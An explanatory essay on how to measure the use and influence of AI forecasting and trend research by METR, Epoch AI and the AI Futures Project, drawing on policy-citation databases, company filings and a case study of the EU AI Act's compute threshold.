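# Measuring who uses AI forecasts and trend research, and what they learn from it

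## What uptake means and why it is hard to observe

A few organisations, most of them small nonprofits, measure how fast artificial intelligence is changing and forecast where it will go. Governments, companies, investors and journalists read what they publish. Research uptake is any use of such work by someone outside the team that made it, from a glance at a chart to a decision it changed. Scholars have studied uptake since at least the 1970s, mainly for social science and health research, often by asking researchers or officials what became of a study. The uptake of AI forecasts and measurements is a newer subject and in some ways harder to study. Most of this work is published as grey literature (web reports, datasets and blog posts outside the journals), and people share it as screenshots. Its readers also hear about AI from many other sources.

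### Who produces the work

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit whose work can be called trend research, since it measures how the inputs and abilities of AI systems change over time. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on hundreds of machine learning models. It now keeps databases on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), AI chips and data centres, and investment. It also runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and built its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath.

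METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, and makes the best-known single chart in the field. The chart plots the "time horizon" of successive AI models, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed as a way to put AI ability in human terms. The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. Finally METR fits a curve for each model that gives the chance of success as tasks get longer. If *t* is the time a human needs, the curve has the form

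P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, which works out as e^(a/b).

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, half of those that take two hours, and 10% of those that take 16 hours. Its 50% time horizon is two hours, and on the same curve its 80% time horizon is about 32 minutes. Both figures refer to how long the tasks take a person. Readers often mistake them for the time the model spends working, but METR's agents typically finish several times faster than the humans.

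A single time-horizon figure is a rough measure. GPT-5 had a time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. He put more weight on the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, than on any one model's score. The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR has since revised the measure, so two people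 who quote "the METR time horizon" a year apart may be quoting different things. The update, published in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI 2027, by contrast, is a story about the near future, with specific dates, in which AI companies automate their own research and build far more capable systems within a few years. The AI Futures Project, also in Berkeley, published it in 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Powerful Predictions* describes how it reached a wide audience through a popular blog, podcasts, social media and a well-designed website.

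The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of specialists and of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) how likely various AI developments are by specific dates, and publishes the probabilities they give. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does this repeatedly, so readers can see how opinion changes.

These producers also use each other's work, which makes influence harder to trace because someone can hold a view that began with METR without having heard of METR. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's figures on Epoch's site. The AI Futures Project has extrapolated from the time horizon to forecast when AI will automate coding, though METR's author warned that one assumption about future growth can move the forecast date from 2028 to 2050. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls the chart a key reference for the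 International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of the science that many officials are likely to encounter first.

### Why anyone measures uptake

The people who pay for AI forecasts and trend research want to know whether the work changes anything. Donors support Epoch AI, private philanthropies provide most of METR's money, and people disagree about whether forecasting deserves as much funding as it gets. *Powerful Predictions* describes a blogger's frustrating search for real uses of forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had commissioned a long list of forecasting questions about AI. The blogger could find no public sign that anybody used the list, but could not rule out that Open Philanthropy used it for internal planning.

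Critics of the work have the opposite worry, that a clear measurement of what makes AI progress fast could help developers, investors or rival states go faster. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and reported that the company's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Nobody has shown that a rival would have gained from the removed evidence.

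The claims about investors are larger and no better supported. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article republished in The Star, describes AI companies competing over time-horizon scores and hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the curve rising. That hope may explain some of the spending. But the article doesn't estimate what the companies would have spent if METR had never drawn the chart. Without such an estimate, neither a funder who wants to credit the chart with the spending nor a critic who wants to blame it has the evidence to do so.

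### From publication to decision

Five things can happen between a report's publication and its effect in the world: someone comes across it (exposure), refers to it in writing (citation), grasps what it claims (understanding), changes a belief, and changes a decision. These don't always happen in sequence, as the example of a hypothetical official shows.

Suppose Ines writes briefings for an energy ministry that must decide how much grid capacity to reserve for data centres. On Monday she sees METR's chart in a newsletter and scrolls past it. On Tuesday she needs a footnote for the sentence "AI is advancing quickly", so she copies METR's web address from another ministry's paper. She has now cited METR without opening the page, and she wrongly thinks a two-hour time horizon means that a model can work alone for two hours. Later that week she reads the method and understands it, but her demand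 forecast doesn't change because she had already assumed similar growth. Even if the chart had raised her forecast, the plan might not have changed, because the minister settled the figure in spring and won't reopen it.

Now suppose a colleague who follows Epoch AI's data tells Ines how quickly training compute is growing, and she then reserves more capacity. Her memo cites only the grid operator's load figures, so a search of government documents won't link her decision to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's server logs won't show a visit from her either. If an interviewer asks what changed her mind, she may well say, sincerely, that everybody was talking about it.

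Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, tried to measure uptake directly. They mailed a questionnaire to social scientists at 55 Canadian universities and asked how far their research from the previous five years had progressed through six stages: the researcher passes on the results, and practitioners then read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a decision, and apply them. Of the 1,229 scholars with usable answers, 361 had not reached the first stage, 800 had reached the stage of being understood, 630 had reached citation, and 412, a third of the total, had reached application.

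A third is a surprisingly high share, probably in part because of the method. The scholars were reporting what other people had understood and decided, which they could only partly know, and an answer of "sometimes" counted as success. The ladder is also cumulative, so each rung presupposes the one below. It would miss a case like Ines's lunch, because a scholar whose work changed a decision without being cited does not meet the third rung.

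Landry and colleagues found that researchers who put more effort into dissemination, such as meeting users to discuss results, were more likely to pass results on and to be cited. They found no significant link between this effort and any of the three stages of use beyond citation. Users' receptiveness was linked to nearly every stage. This pattern is what we would expect if promotion leads to citations more easily than it influences decisions, but the sample shrinks at the higher stages, which makes a modest effect there harder to detect.

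### Three kinds of use

Landry and colleagues also give the definitions that most of this literature relies on. Use is *instrumental* when a study leads people to make specific decisions they would not otherwise have made. It is *conceptual* when the study gives them new ideas or a new reading of the facts without changing a decision. It is *symbolic* when they use the study to legitimate views they already hold. A regulator who takes a legal threshold from a compute dataset makes instrumental use of it. An official who starts to think of AI ability as having a doubling time after seeing METR's chart makes conceptual use of the chart. A lobbyist who already wanted looser rules and presents the chart to support them makes symbolic use of it.

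These categories trace back to the policy scholar Carol Weiss, whose 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (summarised on AcaWiki) lists seven models of how research gets used. Two of the models are instrumental. In one, basic research produces knowledge that then gets applied, and in the other, officials with a problem look up or commission a study that helps solve it. Weiss thought both uncommon in social policy. For a study to settle a decision, somebody with authority must face a well-defined choice that depends partly on information, and clear findings must reach them before they choose, without offending strong political interests. Her "enlightenment" model corresponds to conceptual use, in which general ideas spread through the informed public and shape how people see an issue. Wrong ideas spread this way as easily as right ones. Her political and tactical models cover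 symbolic use, such as an agency citing a study to deflect criticism.

The remaining two models fit none of the three labels. In the interactive model, research is one input among several, alongside those from journalists, planners, aides and interest groups, and no single input accounts for the outcome. In the last model, research itself follows the fashions of its time. This makes uptake hard to measure, because when public concern about AI rises, funders pay for more forecasts and governments write more AI policy, and both increase even if no official reads a forecast. Concern about AI is then a confounder, a factor that affects both the research and the reader and makes them look connected.

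Many later researchers agree with Weiss about what is typical. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the habit of picturing one decision-maker who starts with a question, searches for studies, weighs them and decides. Conaway, recommending an earlier article by Weiss, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use.

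METR's chart seems to have both conceptual and symbolic users. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, Zhengdong Wang, who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The New York Times article describes readers who search the chart for signs of what they already believed. Neither article reports how many readers use the chart in each way.

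### Learning as a difference

The words "would not have been made otherwise" in the definition of instrumental use contain the hardest part of the problem. Learning needs the same clause. For one reader and one claim,

learning = belief with the report − belief without the report

with belief expressed as a probability. The second term is the counterfactual, what the reader would have believed at the same date had nobody published the report.

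In January, Ines thinks there is a 30% chance that data centres will use more than a tenth of her country's electricity by 2030. She reads a report in February, and by June her estimate is 50%. But newspapers and the ministry's consultants would have brought her to 45% by June without the report, so she learned only 5 of those 20 points from it. If instead a consultant would have talked her down to 15% and the report kept her at 30%, she learned 15 points from the report even though her estimate didn't change. Asking people in a survey whether they changed their minds would miss this second kind of learning.

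Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a report, so every method has to use a stand-in for the missing case, usually similar people who did not see the report. The result also depends on what is taken away. Without one Epoch AI report, Ines still has the rest of Epoch AI's work, the press and the companies' own announcements, but without the whole field of AI measurement she has much less. A funder considering a single grant needs the first comparison. A reader who would have heard the same thing elsewhere in September learns it a few months earlier, which may be worth a lot or nothing depending on when she has to decide. A report makes almost no difference to someone who was already convinced, as the blogger thezvi more or less said of himself in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* after reading METR's findings on Anthropic.

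Learning in this sense doesn't have to bring people closer to the truth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can handle in real work. If he is right, readers whose beliefs changed because of those forecasts learned something false, but the change still counts as learning under the formula.

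One can define the effect on a decision the same way, by comparing the choice with and without the report. The two effects may differ in size. If Ines reserves extra capacity whenever her probability passes 50%, a shift from 48% to 52% changes her plan, but a shift from 60% to 90% does not.

### What each kind of evidence can observe

| Kind of evidence | Step it observes | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
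| Citations in policy documents | Citation | Whether the writer read the work or already agreed with it |
| Company filings, investor documents, paid commissions | Citation, or willingness to pay | Whether the company or investor would have acted the same way anyway |
| Web traffic and referral data | Exposure | Who the visitor was and what they took away |
| Interviews, surveys and testimony | Understanding, plus the reader's own account of beliefs and decisions | How far memory and politeness colour the account |
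| Controlled experiments | Understanding and changed belief, against a comparison group | Whether the change lasts, and whether real decision-makers respond alike |
| Natural experiments around releases | Changed behaviour, such as trading or spending | Whether other news at the same moment caused it |

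## Citations in policy documents

Citations are the easiest evidence of readership to count. Government reports are public and dated, and many have footnotes, so a search can count their citations to a given piece of research. Researchers who study policy citations often get their counts from Overton, a commercial database that opened in 2019 and that its company says is the world's largest index of policy documents. Overton's method works best on journal articles, but much AI trend research is published outside journals.

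### How Overton finds a citation

Overton defines a policy document as one written mainly for or by policymakers and issued by a policy-focused organisation. These organisations include governments, intergovernmental organisations such as the World Bank, think tanks and some charities. A "policy citation" in Overton's figures can therefore be one think tank citing another.

Overton's staff choose each source and set filters for what to collect from it. References are hard for the software to find because many policy documents have no bibliography and mix several citation styles. According to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, the software splits the text into chunks, usually paragraphs, and scores each chunk on signs of a reference, such as italics, strings that look like authors' names, journal titles, or "et al." If the score passes a threshold, the software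 extracts the title, source and year and searches for them in Overton's own store of policy documents and in Crossref, a registry where publishers record the DOI (a permanent identifier) of each article. It then scores each search result by how closely it resembles the original paragraph, and accepts the match if that score passes a second threshold.

Raising the thresholds reduces wrong matches but increases missed ones. Overton would rather miss a reference than match it wrongly. It aims for at least 98% of its scholarly matches to be correct and to find at least 80% of scholarly references. If a set of reports contained 1,000 references to journal articles, a system that just met both targets would find 800 of them and add about 16 wrong matches. For most English-language sources, Overton estimates that it finds at least 95% of references to journal articles.

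The result is a long list of pairs of citing and cited documents. A pair counts as a scholarly reference if the cited item is a research publication with a DOI, and as a policy reference if it is another document in Overton's index. Overton also links references to news outlets, so an official's citation of a newspaper's account of METR's chart counts toward the newspaper.

### How often policy documents cite research

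In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the Overton database as of June 2025, which held about 17.5 million documents. Only 7.7% contained a scholarly reference and 10.6% contained a policy reference. A few documents hold most of the references. One in a hundred has 32 or more scholarly references, and the maximum is 14,633.

Coverage is also very uneven. Governments issued 85.7% of the documents, but only 4.7% of government documents cite research, against 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for think tanks. The United States accounts for 40% of the index. English-language documents make up 67.1% of it and supply 83.3% of the scholarly references. Japan has one of the largest collections but few detected references. Murat and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is technical, because the matching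 works best on Western reference styles and local research often has no DOI. Overton had a bigger gap in earlier years. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) quotes a description of its coverage that lists mainland China as an exception. Low counts for Japan or China are therefore poor evidence of what officials there read.

Changes over time are just as easy to misread. *Science cited in policy documents*, an earlier study from the same Leiden group (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024), used a June 2020 version of Overton with 2.73 million documents, 14.5% of which cited at least one scientific publication. The share was down to 7.7% in 2025, but this doesn't show that policymakers lost interest in evidence. The number of documents with a scholarly reference more than tripled, from about 400,000 to about 1.35 million, while the index grew even faster.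 Murat and colleagues think the decline is partly explained by the rising share of government documents, which seldom cite research. Growth in the index can also make a funder's results look better than they are. If policy citations of AI forecasts double in a period when Overton doubles the number of AI documents it holds, the forecasts may be no better known than before.

Fang and colleagues mainly asked what share of research papers policy documents cite. Of 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019, 3.9% had at least one policy citation. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. Policy documents had cited 4.4% of journal articles but only about 0.4% of conference papers, which is relevant to AI because researchers in the field publish much of their work at conferences.

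With rates this low, a count of zero is normal. If a computer science group has published 30 papers, each with a 0.93% chance of a policy citation, there is about a 76% chance that none of them has one, so a funder learns almost nothing from finding none. The rate for AI papers is probably higher today, since these data end before the surge of government interest in AI.

Policy citations also take years to accumulate. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 and 0.8% of those from 2019. In most fields this delay only complicates the counting, but in AI trend research the cited figures may also be out of date. If a ministry cites a METR time horizon 18 months after its release, and time horizons double every six or seven months, the newest models can handle tasks six to eight times longer than the figure in the ministry's report, yet a citation count would treat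 this as successful uptake.

### Where trend research drops out

Preprints (papers that authors post before any journal has reviewed them), web pages and datasets each give Overton a different kind of trouble.

Overton can probably now match citations to papers on arXiv, the free online archive that holds most AI preprints, though its own pages leave some doubt. Its matching guide, last updated in February 2024, says that Overton cannot match scholarly papers missing from Crossref unless it indexes them separately as policy documents. arXiv registers its DOIs with a different agency, DataCite, as the entry for Murat and colleagues' own preprint shows, so under that rule Overton would have missed citations to a paper that existed only on arXiv. By September 2025, however, Overton was telling customers that many of the DOIs in its citation data come from DataCite or the EU Publications Office.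 Neither page mentions arXiv by name or says whether Overton reprocessed older documents, so anyone comparing counts from 2023 and 2026 should test a few known citations by hand.

Overton can count a footnote to a web report as a policy reference only if it treats the organisation that published the report as a policy source. It isn't clear that Epoch AI qualifies. Crossref's *Drawing on the Research Nexus with Policy documents*, an interview with Overton, describes the sources as "in general anyone who's trying to influence a government policy maker". According to Epoch AI's *support us* page, Epoch takes no stance on AI policy and doesn't lobby, though it has done consultations for the UK's science department. Overton also judges whether an organisation is policy-focused by how often government documents cite it, so Epoch AI or METR could qualify that way. Subscribers can look up both names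 in the source list, and should do so before quoting any count.

Overton collects only some of the output of the organisations it indexes. It always tries to collect reports and working papers, and sometimes collects blog posts that comment on policy. It doesn't collect statistical tables or interactive websites with nothing to download, so it may miss Epoch AI's databases, which closely resemble both and may be Epoch's most useful output for officials who work with spreadsheets.

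Suppose Ines, the energy official, now publishes a briefing with six sources on AI.

| What Ines cites | What Overton needs to record it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An English-language journal article | A Crossref entry | Recorded about 95 times in 100 |
| METR's preprint on time horizons | A DataCite entry | Probably recorded now, probably missed in early 2024 |
| METR's web page with the latest chart | METR among its sources, and the page saved as a document | Depends on both |
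| A download from Epoch AI's database | A document to match the dataset to | Probably missed |
| An international body's report that reprints METR's chart | The report in its index | Counts for the international body, not for METR |
| The chart itself, pasted in with "Source: METR" below | A reference it can recognise | Probably missed |

Overton also lets users search the full text of its documents, so searching for an organisation's name can recover some of the missed citations. But METR is also the standard abbreviation for the marginal effective tax rate, which appears in many finance ministry papers. "Epoch" is an ordinary word, and in machine learning it means one pass through the training data. Searchers therefore have to add a second term, such as "time horizon", and then read the results.

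Citations of the same research can also be split across several sources. Policymakers can cite METR's time horizons through the preprint, METR's website, Epoch AI's copy of the figures or a larger report that quotes them. An analyst has to add these together to know how often policymakers cite the work. Otherwise, a think tank that published the same result in a single PDF would look more influential.

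### Which researchers reach AI policy, and by what route

Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, linked Overton's records for intergovernmental organisations (IGOs) to a database of authors. They sorted the 230,737 papers that IGOs had cited into 23 fields. IGOs had cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015. The chance of being cited rose steeply for authors whom IGOs had cited before, and passed 10% for a new paper if any co-author already had eight or more IGO-cited papers.

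In every field a small group gets a large share of the citations. Asatani and colleagues ranked the authors and counted how many it took to account for 30% of the cited papers. In climate modelling it took 258 people, or 0.62% of the cited authors. In data science and AI it took 3.5%, so influence is more spread out there. They also found a tight circle of co-authors at the top of climate modelling, but no such circle in AI research.

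Asatani and colleagues tried to find out whether policy documents cite well-known climate scientists more because they are well known or because their papers are more useful. They paired 2,450 papers by the influential group with papers by other people on nearly the same subject, published within a year of each other. Policy documents had cited 50.1% of the influential group's papers and 28.1% of the others. They suggest the gap may come from close relationships between these scientists and the international bodies. The pairs were matched only on topic and date, though, so the influential group's papers could still be better. Some of the gap may also be scientists citing themselves, because 97 of the 258 had written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports are among the policy documents counted.

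If reputation also matters this much in AI policy, it should help Epoch AI and METR more than their publication format hurts them. Officials who have cited METR once know where to look next time. But Asatani and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out grey literature, so this is a guess based on a related case.

They also looked at the order in which international bodies cite the same paper. The United Nations, the World Bank and the World Health Organization tend to cite first, and smaller specialised bodies follow. In data science and AI they found no single dominant body. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied AI policy more directly in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, using nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and over 1.6 million links to research articles. They sorted the routes from research to policy into four types, by whether a document cites the research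 directly or through another document, and whether several routes reinforce each other. Indirect routes were important, with intergovernmental organisations as the main go-betweens. This is consistent with the lack of a dominant body if several international bodies pass AI research on and none of them leads.

Cao and colleagues also found that research from EU countries mostly informs the policies of the EU and of intergovernmental organisations, while American research informs policy both at home and abroad. A group in Berkeley that wants to know whether European officials use its work will probably miss a good deal if it relies on direct citations in European documents.

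### Following citations of citations

*Following research into the halls of power* describes how a team at the United Nations University (UNU), a research institution within the UN system, used a trial account with Overton to find direct and indirect citations of the university's publications in policy documents. The team first listed the policy documents that cite a UNU paper or name one of its institutes. It then added a second layer of policy documents that cite those in the first. Repeating this step can add further layers indefinitely. Policy documents often cite each other in circles, so a program that does this has to record which documents it has already expanded, or it will never finish.

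Overton gave the exact number of documents citing a given item but listed no more than about 150 of them, so the team repeated each large query once per source (one development bank, then one ministry) and merged the lists. When the team guessed the name of a search filter wrong, Overton returned its whole database of about 27 million documents instead of an error. That total could have been mistaken for a real result.

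The second layer was many times larger than the first. The UNU team calls this "reach" and does not claim that its research caused the policies. I am more sceptical of the second layer than the team is, because of Asatani and colleagues' figures.

Only 0.71% of papers published since 2015 are cited directly by an intergovernmental body, but 93.3% are connected to one through some chain of citations, in one direction or another. Finding such a chain for a particular paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper influenced policy.

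The second layer of citations becomes useful once someone reads the documents in it. For example, METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Suppose 300 policy documents cite the Safety Report. Most will cite it for something else, such as deepfakes or its definition of general-purpose AI. A researcher could draw 50 of the 300 at random and check what each one took from the report. If four of the 50 (8%) took the time horizon, that suggests about 24 of the 300 did. With a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 56, but even the ends of that range are better estimates of METR's indirect use than 300.

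### What a report does with its sources

Opening the document also shows what the writer did with the research. A simple scheme has four codes:

- **Data reproduced:** the document reprints figures or a chart from the source, as a July 2026 note by Federal Reserve staff does with METR's data.
- **Input to a calculation:** the writer uses the source's figures to work out a new one.
- **Supporting reference:** the source backs up a sentence that would read the same with a different source in the footnote.
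- **Passing mention:** the document names the source and doesn't rely on it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, compares countries on AI investment, performance and adoption. Its first 39 footnotes, in the opening sections on what AI is and what it may do for economic growth, do not cite Epoch AI or METR. Both organizations work on subjects that fit with the metrics the report covers later.

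Eleven of the 39 citations accompany reproduced data. Nine of these identify the studies in a table of estimates of AI's effect on GDP, and two are for figures on railway investment in the nineteenth century. Two more citations are for a calculation in which the Council divided a think tank's figure of $2 trillion for the economic gain from information technology by the 2009 US GDP of $14.5 trillion, to get a boost of about 14%. The other 26 are supporting references or passing mentions. For example, the Council twice cites the internet company Cloudflare for the meaning of "large language model", which it could have taken from any decent glossary.

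Two-thirds of these footnotes could be replaced with others without changing the argument, but a raw count gives them the same weight as the rest. A database would also miss some of the more important footnotes, because four of the nine GDP studies are web publications by companies (Oxford Economics, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and PricewaterhouseCoopers), and such publications seldom have DOIs.

The coding needs another column for whether the writer accepts the source. The Council's table begins with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise US GDP by 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years. In the text, the Council argues that AI investment in the first half of 2025 seems to rule out the lowest estimates, including his. Its evidence is an annualised 1.3% addition to GDP from AI investment, a figure that has a long footnote about railways but no source. Whoever calculated that figure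 influenced the paragraph more than most of the people cited in the footnotes, but a citation search won't find them.

### Did the EU take its compute threshold from Epoch AI?

Some accounts credit Epoch AI with the training compute threshold in the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). The company behind such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. If the drafters took the threshold from Epoch AI's data on training compute, that would be a clear and important case of instrumental use.

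*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) seems to connect Epoch AI with the threshold. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service, published the study, and one of its four authors is Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. Anyone who searches for Epoch AI and the threshold together is likely to come across it. But the study came too late to be the origin of the number. The EU's Council and Parliament reached their final agreement on the Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Joint Research Centre ran the pool of outside experts that produced the study from September 2024 to June 2025.

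Epoch AI's data could have had an earlier influence, since its collection began two years before the final agreement and the Joint Research Centre had been advising on the Act since 2020. An official could have used Epoch AI's estimates to see which models a given threshold would cover. In their account of the Centre's work on the Act, the editors mention two outside experts who helped with an internal study after the agreement, but they don't mention Epoch AI's data in the period before it.

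The number itself doesn't help show which estimates were used, because somebody who wanted a threshold near the largest models of the time would probably have chosen a power of ten anyway. An odd figure found in only one database would be much better evidence of its source.

To find out whether Epoch AI influenced the EU's 10^25 threshold, a researcher would have to find the draft in which the number first appears and ask the negotiators which sources they consulted. Even if they used a table from Epoch AI, its effect on the law would depend on what else they could have used. If other estimates available in 2023 gave the same order of magnitude, the EU would probably have chosen the same threshold without Epoch AI, and the table would only have saved the drafters some work.

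The documents do establish influence on how the Commission applies the Act. The Centre's 15 experts advised on the Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. Sevilla and his co-authors recommended that the Commission use compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that it count by default all the computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also warned that the link between training compute and ability has weakened, partly because newer systems do more of their calculation while answering a question. The editors note that these are the authors' opinions and not the Commission's position.

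None of this would appear as a citation of Epoch AI. Sevilla is listed as an author, and anyone who later cites the study will cite the Joint Research Centre.

The Act allows the threshold to change as the technology develops, and a change would provide a better test of influence than the original number does. The recommendation to aim for the top 10 to 20 models is specific and dated, so if the Commission later moves the threshold and gives that aim as its reason, the idea could at least be traced to particular people.

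## Company filings, investor documents and paid commissions

Companies publish much less of their reasoning than governments do. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about its business and its risks, but not which AI forecasts its managers believe. A search for Epoch AI or METR in corporate documents therefore covers texts that lawyers and bankers wrote for other reasons. Some companies and investment firms also pay Epoch AI for research, which is a different kind of evidence from a citation.

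### Searching filings and earnings calls

The biggest free collection of corporate documents is EDGAR, the database of the US share market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies file their annual reports there on Form 10-K. Before they first sell shares to the public, they file a Form S-1, which contains the prospectus describing the company to buyers. According to the SEC's *Full-Text Search Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, users can search the full text of every electronic filing since 2001, including attachments, for an exact phrase or for two terms within a chosen number of words of each other.

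The search ignores capitalization, so "Epoch" also returns cryptocurrency companies, which use the word for a fixed period of time on a blockchain. "AI 2027" can match any table in which a company name ending in "AI" comes before a year. More specific searches avoid most of these false matches.

| Search on EDGAR | What it should find | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Epoch AI" | Epoch AI by name | Sentences where "epoch" and "AI" happen to be neighbours |
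| "Model Evaluation and Threat Research" | METR by its full name | Misses writers who use only the abbreviation |
| METR NEAR(10) "time horizon" | Discussion of METR's chart | Misses a bare "Source: METR" |
| "AI 2027" "AI Futures" | The scenario together with its publisher | Misses writers who name only the scenario |
| FrontierMath OR "Epoch Capabilities Index" | Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark and its combined index of model ability | Includes companies that report their own model's score |

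Searching EDGAR for "METR" also returns passages about a tax rate with the same abbreviation. Excluding the word "tax" would remove nearly every annual report, because EDGAR drops any document that contains an excluded word and nearly all annual reports discuss tax. Searching for "time horizon" alone doesn't work either, since investment funds use the phrase for how long a client plans to hold an asset.

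The number of search results overstates the number of companies. If a company files an S-1, amends it three times and then files a final prospectus, and each version names METR twice, the search finds ten mentions in five filings, but one company made one decision to cite METR. It is better to count companies and date each by the first filing in which the passage appears. To follow a trend, researchers should divide by the number of companies that discuss AI at all, which has grown quickly. Software such as EdgarTools' *Full-Text Search & Grep* has one search for finding filings that contain a phrase and another for finding the phrase within a filing. The second search matters because somebody has to read the paragraph and code what the company did with the source, as with policy documents.

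Covering earnings calls, in which executives present results and take questions from analysts, requires a separate search of transcripts, which commercial services sell. A search for "METR" could miss some mentions, because a transcriber who has never heard of the organization may well type "meter". The speaker also matters, because an analyst's question about METR's chart is evidence of what the analyst has read, not the executive.

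The notes that banks and research firms write for paying clients would be even more useful. According to the New York Times article that The Star republished, Wall Street investors are among the chart's most intense followers. But outsiders can't search most of these notes, and a fund's internal memos are even harder to get.

A simpler kind of text study counts how many companies mention AI in filings or calls. These counts measure interest in AI but provide almost no information about the sources companies use. A company can mention AI without having read a forecast, because it sells AI, sees it as a threat or thinks the word appeals to investors.

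### What recent prospectuses cite

Ordinary web and news searches found no prospectus that names Epoch AI or METR. This is a weak check because search engines may cover only part of a document several hundred pages long. The EDGAR searches above are the proper test. Still, the sources that prospectuses do cite suggest that few name either organization.

Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, filed to sell shares in 2026. The Business section of its prospectus cites nine outside organisations in its passages on the company's industry and market. They include IDC and Bloomberg Intelligence for market forecasts, Pew and Gallup for surveys, and Artificial Analysis, which measures AI systems independently, for the claim that Cerebras has the fastest service on the market. Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project aren't among the nine, though they could appear in the charts, which are image files that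 a text search can't read.

Cerebras relies most on forecasts of market size, citing Bloomberg Intelligence for a market that grows from $251 billion in 2025 to $672 billion in 2029. Epoch AI and METR mostly measure computation and ability, and a company would need several more assumptions to estimate the size of its market from those. Cerebras also argues that newer models need far more computation to answer questions. Epoch AI has studied this trend too, but Cerebras gives no source for its argument, and by 2026 it could have picked up the idea almost anywhere in the industry.

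Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the filing is nearly 440 pages long and that it cites IDC's estimate of AI's cumulative economic impact, $22.5 trillion through 2031, as probably too low. Anthropic also suggested a $40 trillion opportunity, which it calculated from the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. A passage on AI's wider economic effects, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, refers to Anthropic's own economic modelling and its index of how people use its models. Anthropic has less need to cite Epoch AI because it has its own data and economists.

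### Why a missing citation proves little

If a search of Anthropic's S-1 finds no mention of METR, that doesn't show that Anthropic's managers ignore METR. The company had invited METR in, and METR's 11 weeks of work there lasted until late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so the work overlapped with preparation of the prospectus. METR was measuring Anthropic's progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on the blog thezvi, interprets this as the company's core business plan.

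Many people handle a prospectus before it is published. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 lists ten lawyers from two outside firms and four people at the company to receive copies. Companies also remove information from drafts. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* reports that an earlier draft of SpaceX's S-1 put the cost of its first two Colossus II computing clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, but the filed version omitted the figure. If a company will remove even a number that makes it look good, there is little reason to expect it to list what its managers read.

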